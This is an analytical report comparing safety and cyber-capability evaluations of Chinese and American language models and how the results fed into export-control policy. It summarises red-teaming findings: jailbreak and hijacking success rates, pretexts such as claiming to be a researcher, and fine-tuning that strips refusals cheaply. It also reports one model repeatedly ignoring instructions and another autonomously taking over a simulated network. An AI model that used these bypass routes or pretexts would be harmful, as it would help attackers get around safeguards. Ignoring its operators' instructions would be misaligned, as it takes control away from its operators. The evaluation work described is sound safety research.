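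None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to write new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one harmful task and one place to hide the attack.

CAISI's tests might not reveal hidden behaviour a developer had planted. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

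### Filters on and filters off

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It accessed the American models through their makers' cloud services and changed the conditions for them depending on the test.

| Type of test | American models | Chinese models | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and hijacking | Public versions, with system-level safeguards on | Bare weights | How easily can someone misuse or hijack the model in the form available to them? |
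| Capability | System-level safeguards off | Bare weights | How much can the model do when filters don't get in the way? |

Testing Claude with Anthropic's filters and GLM-5.2 with none is realistic, since that is what users get unless they add filters to GLM-5.2 themselves. But the results can't show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably, because a filter may have blocked a biology question that Opus 4.8 itself would have answered. In 2025, the results for gpt-oss helped separate the effects of filters from those of training, but the comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus and GPT-5.5 has no equivalent results.

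This arrangement favours the American models, which makes GLM-5.2's good results more impressive. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack without outside protection. Its poor results in biology are harder to interpret, because the filters may account for some of the gap.

The results also don't describe Z.ai's own service. CAISI didn't test it, and noted that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards.

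Turning off the American models' filters makes sense in a capability test, because otherwise a blocked task would look like a lack of skill. With the filters off, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, compared with 21.4 for GLM-5.2. But the public can't get the American models without filters, so an attacker has to choose between a stronger model with filters and a weaker one without them, and may reasonably prefer the weaker one.

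CAISI left refusal training in place in every model for both kinds of test. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, so CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. Removing the refusals would make little difference to exploit development, which GLM-5.2 already did without refusing.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment on 23 July. They ran only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and all of them were about hacking.

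NIST reported that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a slightly lower score in the assessment it published six days earlier. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running an attacker's code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

The other main test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it.

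| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts for the best two |

K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can take over a small, poorly defended network without human help, once someone has given it access and told it to attack. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route for the attacker to follow.

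The assessment's only finding on safeguards is that K3's did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The evaluators noticed this while measuring its skill. They did not report tests of openly malicious requests, jailbreaks or hijacking, so K3 might have refused the 30 requests that GLM-5.2 mostly refused. The two models behaved alike on exploit development.

### The UK estimate of the lag in hacking

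UK AISI has also estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks. This lag is roughly how long network defenders have before attackers can run today's best hacking capabilities without safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with the 6 to 10 months UK AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

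The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks on specific skills, such as finding flaws in websites or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4 Pro matched a model five months older. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

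V4 Pro doesn't quite fit the range. It did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier in hacking even when it came out. The institute treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also thought its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't tuned its methods to maximize their performance.

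CAISI's estimates are compatible with these. It also estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking, and its eight-month estimate for V4 Pro covered mathematics, science and other subjects as well as hacking.

UK AISI wrote that its tests of recent open models were "largely unimpeded" by safeguards. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but complied after the testers tried again a few times. They didn't need to jailbreak the model or change its weights. Like CAISI's exploit tasks, these were technical exercises, so the finding is consistent with GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious requests.

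The Chinese models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, though more attempts won't help with a step that V4 Pro can't do at all.

UK AISI warned that its estimate might not remain accurate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded, and it couldn't predict whether open models would match them.

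### GLM-5.3 and the September findings

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a much stronger hacking model, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to the few organisations with access to Mythos.

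Of those protections, only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulations, but the same attacks never succeeded against "safeguarded" Claude models. The paper concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, but that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards.

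Anthropic was again testing a competitor, and Z.ai had presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's policy of restricting access to Mythos. The comparison with Claude has the same limitation as CAISI's, because "safeguarded" presumably includes filters outside the model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders as well as attackers.

Evaluators with no Claude models to sell also found that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable:

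- CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues noted.
- Irregular, an AI security research firm, found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
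- Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These results partly answer the question UK AISI had left open. If GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, an open model took only about four months to catch up with one of the April jumps. There is less evidence about its safeguards. Anthropic's bypass rates for GLM-5.3 look much worse than GLM-5.2's results on CAISI's malicious requests, but the two tests used different models, tasks and attacks. Refusals in Z.ai's models may have become weaker, or Anthropic may have tested the kind of technical work that GLM-5.2 never refused either.

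### Changes since the 2025 evaluation

GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks fairly well and public hijacking attacks completely, whereas CAISI's 2025 results could give the impression that Chinese models were uniformly insecure. It also appeared more robust than the other Chinese models CAISI tested alongside it, including DeepSeek's V4, so its results don't show that Chinese developers in general have improved. A buyer would learn more from a test of the particular model than from the nationality of its developer.

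The biology results are closer to those of 2025. GLM-5.2 still answered far more sensitive questions than the American models, and V4 Pro refused fewer than 30 per cent of risky prompts in SecureBio's larger test.

Hacking skill has changed the most. In 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 would help with almost any attack but failed 60 per cent of the Cybench challenges, so its lack of skill limited the harm from its weak refusals. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network on its own, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it.

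## Results with other comparison models and test conditions

Most of the tests that officials cite compare a Chinese open-weight model with American models available only through their developers' services. A difference in their results could come from the developer's country, the openness of the weights or the amount of safety training. Separating these causes requires testing a wider mix of models, including American open-weight ones, and pairs that differ in only one respect.

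### Open-weight models from three countries

In November 2025, ten months after its test of R1, Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of eight open-weight models. Cisco first sent each model 1,024 single prompts from its private collection. It then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, hold conversations with each one, usually of five to ten turns, and adapt its approach to the replies.

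| Model | Developer | Country | Attack success, single prompts (per cent) | Attack success, conversations (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | France | 22.0 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | United States | 16.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | China | 12.7 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | China | 18.1 | 79.7 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | United States | 6.4 | 54.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | China | 7.4 | 48.4 |
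| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | United States | 6.4 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | United States | 15.3 | 25.9 |

On single prompts, the Chinese models average 12.7 per cent and the American ones 11.2, a very small difference. In conversations, the averages are 71 and 52 per cent, but the American models range from 26 to 87 and the Chinese ones from 48 to 86. Nationality alone therefore does not reliably predict a model's score in these tests.

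The best score, from Gemma 3 1B, may also be misleading. The model has only about a billion parameters and may have failed to follow some of the conversations. Without it, the American average rises to 60 per cent.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each attack had worked, and a weak judge can misclassify a vague reply as harmful. Cisco warned of false positives and negatives. It also left the sample size unclear. It reported 499 conversations "across all models", or about 62 for each, but testing all 96 harmful aims with all five strategies would take 480 conversations per model. If there were only 62, DeepSeek's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and Llama's higher score could be due to chance. The difference between either of them and gpt-oss is too large to be due to chance.

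Chang and her co-authors attributed the differences to the developers' priorities. They noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't address safety or security in their technical reports, and that Meta expected the companies using Llama to add their own protections. Zhipu had tested GLM-4.5 for safety and admitted "room for improvement". Its model did much better than the other two Chinese ones. Cisco inferred this explanation from documents and did not measure how much safety training each model had received, but it fits the scores better than nationality does.

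### Closed American models

Closed models vary at least as much. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed American models for Cisco in 2026. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 8 per cent of the time against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 11 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5, 25 per cent against GPT-5.4, 73 per cent against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 88 per cent against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. These scores should not be ranked together with those from the 2025 study, which used different prompts and procedures. But an American buyer who avoided DeepSeek V3.1 because of its 80 per cent rate could easily have chosen a closed American model with a similar weakness.

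The models' ranking also depended on the type of attack. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time against Amazon's Nova Micro and 18 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. Longer attacks succeeded 31 per cent of the time against Nova Micro and 73 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro.

The organisation Tech Against Terrorism compared open and closed models by grading nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. It tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, used no jailbreaks and asked each question once. *Guardrails Under Test*, an account of the pilot published in 2026, ranks Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. It concludes that the dividing line in safety is not between open and closed models.

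The exact ranking is uncertain because each model gave about 90 answers, and only four of the models were closed. Tech Against Terrorism also has a stake in the subject because it wants more public benchmarks by specialists like itself. Its result still matches Cisco's on the main point, that some open-weight models refuse better than some closed ones.

Chinese models have more consistently done worse on weapons questions. In April 2026, Yong and colleagues compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they found that K2.5 had similar capabilities to the two American models but refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Some of the researchers came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which competes with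 Moonshot. CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 and SecureBio's for DeepSeek are consistent with this finding, but SecureBio also found that some American models from 2025 refused only about a tenth of its risky prompts.

### Changing one thing at a time

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to a controlled test of Cisco's theory about R1's training. It compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with the distilled version that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's outputs. Both versions have open weights and the same American origin, so any difference between them must come from DeepSeek's extra training.

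They also compared R1 with V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, and included OpenAI's closed o3-mini. GPT-4o judged the answers. The scores are the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely:

| Test | Number of prompts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 trained on R1's outputs | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of harmful requests | 5,694 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
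| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a tool for running code | 500 | 70.4 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Carrying out targeted phishing | 200 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

DeepSeek's training made Llama less safe on all four tests. The drop of about 5 points on cyberattacks could be chance, but the 27-point drop on running code could not. DeepSeek was teaching the model to reason and presumably did not mean to remove its refusals. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training weakened them as a side effect. Other researchers had already seen this happen with ordinary fine-tuning.

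This gives some support to Cisco's January 2025 suggestion that distillation weakens safeguards, but only for the smaller distilled models, not for R1 itself.

R1 was 13 points safer than V3 on the broad test but 33 points less safe when it could run code. The unmodified Llama, an American model, did almost as badly as the DeepSeek models on phishing.

R1's unsafe answers were also more useful to an attacker. Zhou and colleagues had another model rate the persuasion, rapport and argument in the phishing conversations on a scale from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 averaged 2.17. Neither model ever refused on this test, so a count of refusals would not show this difference.

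Reasoning can also help models resist attacks. In Conley and Chang's study, switching on Grok's reasoning mode halved the success rate of longer attacks and cut that of single prompts from 34 to 24 per cent. This comparison measures the effect of switching on a mode, not of training a model to reason, and xAI may have taught Grok to use its reasoning to check requests. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that R1 usually refused a request if its reasoning included a check on whether the request was safe, but the reasoning often included no such check.

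Tech Against Terrorism gave the same models requests with the same technical content and changed only the stated reason. The models answered 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher. That 25-point change is larger than the 20-point difference between the American and Chinese averages in Cisco's conversations. Two testers could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model because one wrote more openly malicious prompts.

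### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in 2025, in an appendix to the research paper that made the cover of *Nature* that September. The company had an interest in a good result, and R1 did well when tested as part of DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek also published results for R1 without the service's protections.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a two-stage filter. Software first checks each user's message for words on a list. If it finds one, DeepSeek V3 reviews the exchange against written safety standards, and the service can withdraw the answer.

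DeepSeek ran three kinds of test. It combined scores from six public benchmarks, four of them from Stanford's HELM project. It wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. Finally, it combined those questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

| Model | Average safety score, six benchmarks | HarmBench safety score | Unsafe answers to plain questions (per cent) | Unsafe answers after jailbreaks (per cent) |
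|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6 | 83.3 | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 72.7 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3 | 83.0 | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 with filter | 96.3 | 96.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 without filter | 91.5 | 67.0 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 with filter | 95.0 | 89.3 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 without filter | 85.9 | 35.0 | 25.2 | 85.9 |

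(R1's two scores of 85.9 measure different things and match by coincidence.)

R1 scored 95.0 with its filter, slightly above the average of 93.9 for the four models from other companies, but came last when its score fell to 85.9 without the filter. The whole drop comes from HarmBench, the only benchmark for which DeepSeek reported separate scores with and without the filter.

DeepSeek attributed R1's poor HarmBench score to copyright, because R1 would write out song lyrics on request. This can't be the main reason, because copyright requests make up only a quarter of HarmBench's text requests. A model that failed all of them and nothing else would score 75, but R1 scored 35. If DeepSeek used the full text set, R1 must also have failed more than half of the other requests.

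Part of the problem was R1's visible reasoning. Its HarmBench score rose from 35 to 58 when DeepSeek graded only the final answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that R1's reasoning was usually less safe than its answers. A company can hide the reasoning from its customers, but not from people who run the weights themselves.

DeepSeek's own jailbreak results agree with the American testers' results. Its researchers got unsafe answers from the bare R1 in 86 per cent of cases, far more than from any other model in the table. This makes the finding hard to dismiss as American bias.

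The same results also count against explaining R1's vulnerability by its Chinese origin alone. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, also a Chinese open-weight model, resisted the jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o. V3 did only slightly worse, although it has the same base model, developer and country of origin as R1. R1 became so easy to jailbreak during the training that DeepSeek gave it but not V3.

DeepSeek scored its foreign competitors with their makers' filters on, so whether R1 did better than Claude depends on whether R1's filter was also on. With both filters on, Claude gave six times as many unsafe answers to jailbreaks as R1, which is a comparison of two commercial services. With only Claude's filter on, R1 gave more than three times as many as Claude, but this compares a downloadable model with a commercial service. Neither ratio measures how well the two companies trained their models to refuse.

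The filtered service also rejected 87 per cent of the jailbreak prompts and 27 per cent of the plain questions, while the unfiltered model rejected 6 per cent of the plain questions. DeepSeek preferred safe, informative answers to rejections and scored its multilingual test on that basis.

An AI governance researcher who reviewed the *Nature* paper for another journal called the safety evaluation very thorough but objected that all of it was static. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, the researcher argues that real attackers adapt and that fixed tests can't detect this. DeepSeek used a large collection of jailbreaks but, unlike Cisco's software, did not keep revising them until one worked. The filter may therefore hold up less well against a determined attacker than the low rate of 4.3 per cent suggests.

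### How the choice of attack changes the gap

The difference in vulnerability between DeepSeek and OpenAI models can almost disappear under some attacks. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Wu, Li and Ni (2025) used HarmBench requests with seven kinds of attack. Handwritten jailbreaks worked 41 per cent of the time on the largest DeepSeek model in the study and 2.6 per cent on GPT-4 Turbo. With one automated method, the rates were 53 per cent for the DeepSeek model and 58 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo.

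OpenAI's training against known jailbreaks would explain this, and may also explain part of the gap in CAISI's 2025 test. A tester can widen the gap by choosing familiar jailbreaks or narrow it by choosing a persistent search.

The study has serious weaknesses, however. Wu and colleagues tested only distilled versions of R1 and copied the GPT scores from the original HarmBench paper. For the automated method above, they write that success rates on DeepSeek models were often below 1 per cent, but their table lists rates of 37 to 53 per cent.

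Their explanation doesn't work either. They credit some of the results to DeepSeek's "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each word. R1 has that design, but the distilled versions don't, because they are Qwen and Llama models.

The age of the comparison model matters too. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, which OpenAI released in the same month as R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had also done better than R1 in earlier tests. The older GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, seemed to have done worse than R1, although nobody had checked its answers by hand.

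#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards in May 2026 (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three jailbreaks worked 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every subject. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare one. The quickest was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged.

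V4 Pro's perfect refusal rate seems to contradict SecureBio's finding that the model refused fewer than 30 per cent of risky biology prompts, but the requests probably differed. A developer can easily train a model to refuse someone who announces a plan to make a weapon, but a technical question that would worry a biologist may contain no obvious warning sign. Tech Against Terrorism's experiment with stated reasons suggests that the reason a user gives can have a large effect on refusals.

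Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official programming interface rather than their own copy of the weights. In DeepSeek's own 2025 tests of R1, the company's filter had blocked nearly all the jailbreaks. Either DeepSeek did not run such a filter on this interface, or the filter failed. V4 Pro kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming while jailbroken, so the jailbreaks did not produce only nonsense.

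FAR.AI did not publish the number of prompts it used, and it did not test another company's model in the same way. The result is strong evidence that V4 Pro's safeguards were weak, but it does not show how much weaker they were than an American model's.

### What a fair comparison needs

These studies suggest six conditions for a fair comparison of safeguards:

- Same access. The tester uses every model through its maker's service, or runs every model from its weights.
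- Same date. The models came out within a few months of each other, so that one developer hasn't had an extra year to learn from published jailbreaks.
- Same safeguards. Filters are on for all the models or off for all of them. In capability tests, off is usually better. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the American models in the British and American test of K3 ran without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have.
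- Equal attack effort. Each model faces the same number of attempts, and the tester looks for the attacks that work best on that model, as CAISI recommends.
- Disclosed items. The tester publishes the requests or, if they are dangerous, their number, their subjects and the scoring rule.
- Error bars. The tester says how much the score might change with another sample, as Conley and Chang did for all 15 models.

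None of the four tests that figure most in the policy debate meets all six:

| Condition | Anthropic's biology questions (R1-0528) | Cisco's jailbreaks (R1) | CAISI's jailbreaks, 2025 (DeepSeek) | CAISI's safeguard tests, 2026 (GLM-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same access | Not stated | Not stated | Only for gpt-oss | No: Chinese weights, American services |
| Same date | Yes | No: R1 was newer than all five others | Yes for V3.1, no for R1 | Roughly |
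| Same safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Only for gpt-oss | No: filters on for American models only |
| Equal attack effort | Same questions, no jailbreak | Same method, number of attempts not stated | Same common jailbreak for all | Yes: best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model |
| Disclosed items | Number only | Public collection, but not which 50 requests | Prompts reportedly public | Number and type of hacking requests |
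| Sampling error | 24 questions: a refusal rate of 17 per cent could be anything from 5 to 37 | 50 requests: 93 to 100 per cent | Gap of 86 points, too large for chance even with ten requests per model | 30 hacking requests, each worth 3.3 points |

By these conditions, the fairest pair of models in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test is DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss. Cisco tested V3.1 and the smaller version of gpt-oss a few months later with other attacks, which makes it possible to see the gap under three kinds of attack:

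| Attack | DeepSeek V3.1 (per cent) | gpt-oss (per cent) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's single prompts | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Cisco's conversations | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| CAISI's common jailbreak | 95 to 100 | 6 to 10 | 85 or more |

DeepSeek's V3.1 did worse than OpenAI's gpt-oss in every test, so OpenAI trained its open-weight model to refuse more reliably. But the gap ranges from 12 percentage points to at least 85, and the figure that reached officials came from the attack with the largest gap. Cisco's conversational attacks also succeeded against gpt-oss 40 per cent of the time, a weakness not apparent from the model's results on CAISI's jailbreak.

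### Removing the safeguards altogether

All of these comparisons assume that the attacker can only send prompts. An attacker who can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, has a more powerful option. On 3 February 2025, three days after Cisco published its test of R1, FAR.AI reported that it had removed the safeguards from four models this way.

In *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), FAR.AI fine-tuned four models. Three were closed American models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune these models through their services, so FAR.AI didn't need the weights. The fourth was a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Each model's answers to harmful requests were scored on how specific and convincing they were. Before the fine-tuning, all four models refused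 nearly every request, and the highest score was 6 per cent, for Gemini. Afterwards, all four scored above 80 per cent and hardly ever refused.

FAR.AI also tried about a dozen jailbreaks on these models and on the full R1, without retraining them. R1 seemed somewhat less robust than the others, though the differences varied a lot between jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks were much less effective than fine-tuning.

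A high score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean a more dangerous model. One version of the distilled R1 scored over 93 per cent, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had fallen badly. They reported results for a different version, which they had checked by hand.

The closed models were as easy to corrupt as the open one. Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the closed models' answers would have stopped their attacks, and criticised the companies for not having one. The companies could also have stopped offering fine-tuning, but DeepSeek could do neither for weights that people had already downloaded.

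Later work suggests that removing safety training stays cheap as open-weight models improve. Nexairi reports that Yong and colleagues cut Kimi K2.5's refusals of HarmBench requests from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, using less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of an expert's time. The model kept nearly all of its capabilities. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot included two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

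None of these studies retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI has said that it took steps to make malicious fine-tuning harder, as have Google, Meta and Microsoft for their open-weight models, according to Chang and colleagues. These steps may make refusals harder to remove, but *Guardrails Under Test* reports that no developer of open-weight models has publicly and convincingly shown refusals that people can't remove.

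For someone who downloads the weights and has a few hundred dollars, the large gap between gpt-oss and DeepSeek in CAISI's jailbreak test may mean only a few hours of extra work.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that developers should also test each model without its safety training and assume it will help with any request as well as it can. Such a test would rank models by capability, and the American models of 2025 and 2026 were ahead of the Chinese ones on most capability measures.

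## From test results to export controls

In late January 2025, a few days before he described Anthropic's bioweapons test on ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei published an essay called *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Investors had just sold Nvidia shares because they thought R1 made chips less important. Amodei thought R1 made the controls "even more existentially important", in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his argument that if China can't get those chips, only the United States and its allies will have such AI for a while, and that this temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better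 AI.

This argument is about power between states, and it would work just as well if R1 refused every dangerous request. But Amodei and others soon began discussing chip controls and safety failures in the same interviews, submissions and hearings. They are more consistent than one might expect in whether they use the test results to support their case for controls or only mention them alongside it.

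### Amodei's reasons for controlling chips

On ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that a Chinese company would probably get tens of thousands of chips, some of them smuggled. He wanted the controls to prevent purchases of around a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He recommended banning the H20 chip because it was good at inference (running a trained model), which reasoning models such as R1 need a lot of.

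Amodei also argued that a lead would make AI safer. If American developers were two years ahead, they could spend six months of that time making their systems safe and still be ahead. Without a lead, opponents of any American safety law would object that it would let China overtake the United States, an objection he called "absolutely correct".

The bioweapons result came up later, when the host asked Amodei whether he had a message for DeepSeek. He used it to urge the company's engineers to take safety seriously, and didn't connect it to the H20. He had already said that most of his essay would have been "almost entirely the same" if DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private and only sold access. His concern was that a Chinese company had built a strong model. With private weights, DeepSeek could have filtered every request and banned suspicious users, so the missing safeguards would have been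 easy to fix. If keeping the weights private would hardly have changed his case for chip controls, that case can't depend much on the bioweapons test.

### The submissions to the White House

Anthropic kept the two subjects apart in its March 2025 submission. Anthropic cited R1's answers about biological weapons to show that the government needed to be able to test new models quickly, whether foreign or American. Its section on chips came next and didn't mention the result. There it asked the administration to:

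- control the H20
- require anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips
- lower the number of H100s, then 1,700, that buyers in many countries could order without a licence
- give BIS more money for enforcement

The argument for these measures was that they would slow China's development of powerful AI. The finding that R1 would discuss weapons supports the request for government testing quite well, since the public learned of it only because a competitor happened to check.

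A week later, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in the company's submission that DeepSeek's models explained how to commit offences such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft more readily than other models did. The same page links to Cisco's jailbreak test. Lehane said this difference reflected the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property, but a jailbreak test cannot show that. He did not mention that 43 of Cisco's 50 attacks had succeeded against OpenAI's own GPT-4o.

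OpenAI's proposals on export controls do not rely on the sentence and are largely about winning customers. Lehane wanted to keep the Biden administration's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top tier and drop the caps on how much computing power those countries could buy. This would have loosened the controls for much of the world while keeping China in the bottom tier, under tight restrictions.

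Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder, a German news site about AI, noted that neither addressed the threat that open models like R1 posed to its business of selling access to closed ones.

### DeepSeek in Congress

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025, eleven weeks after Cisco's test. Its four main findings are that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, slants its answers to suit the Party, probably copied American models, and appears to use large numbers of Nvidia chips. None of these findings concerns jailbreaks or biological weapons, and the report cites Cisco's blog post only in a footnote about user data going to China.

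The committee based its case for new chip controls on DeepSeek's hardware. It cited an estimate that the company had access to 60,000 Nvidia chips, half of them H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence when DeepSeek built R1. It recommended controlling the H20 and restricting remote access to American chips. It also wanted BIS to describe dangerous models by their abilities, for example "capable of assisting in the creation of weapons", as well as by the computing power used to train them. A model's refusal rate wouldn't help anyone apply such a capability-based standard.

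The committee's report can't have had much influence on the first new restriction. Commerce was already imposing new limits on AI chips when the report appeared, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* notes that the licence requirement for H20 sales could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion.

A week earlier, a House Science subcommittee had held its own hearing on DeepSeek. Fist (2025) testified for the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, he worried that Chinese models might contain undetectable backdoors or spread propaganda. He thought the danger from chatbots alone was probably not acute, but that the risk would grow once people used the models as agents. He argued for chip controls because DeepSeek depended on American technology,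 which gave Washington leverage. He quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was never money but the embargo on high-end chips.

*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025) came closest to explaining why R1 refused so few requests. Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, described DeepSeek's "lightweight alignment" for V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek had relied on example answers and automated filtering, whereas leading American developers also paid people to rank large numbers of answers. Her account is a description of DeepSeek's methods, not a test of the resulting model. Her three recommendations, none of which concerned chips, were to support open research, reward transparency and protect personal data.

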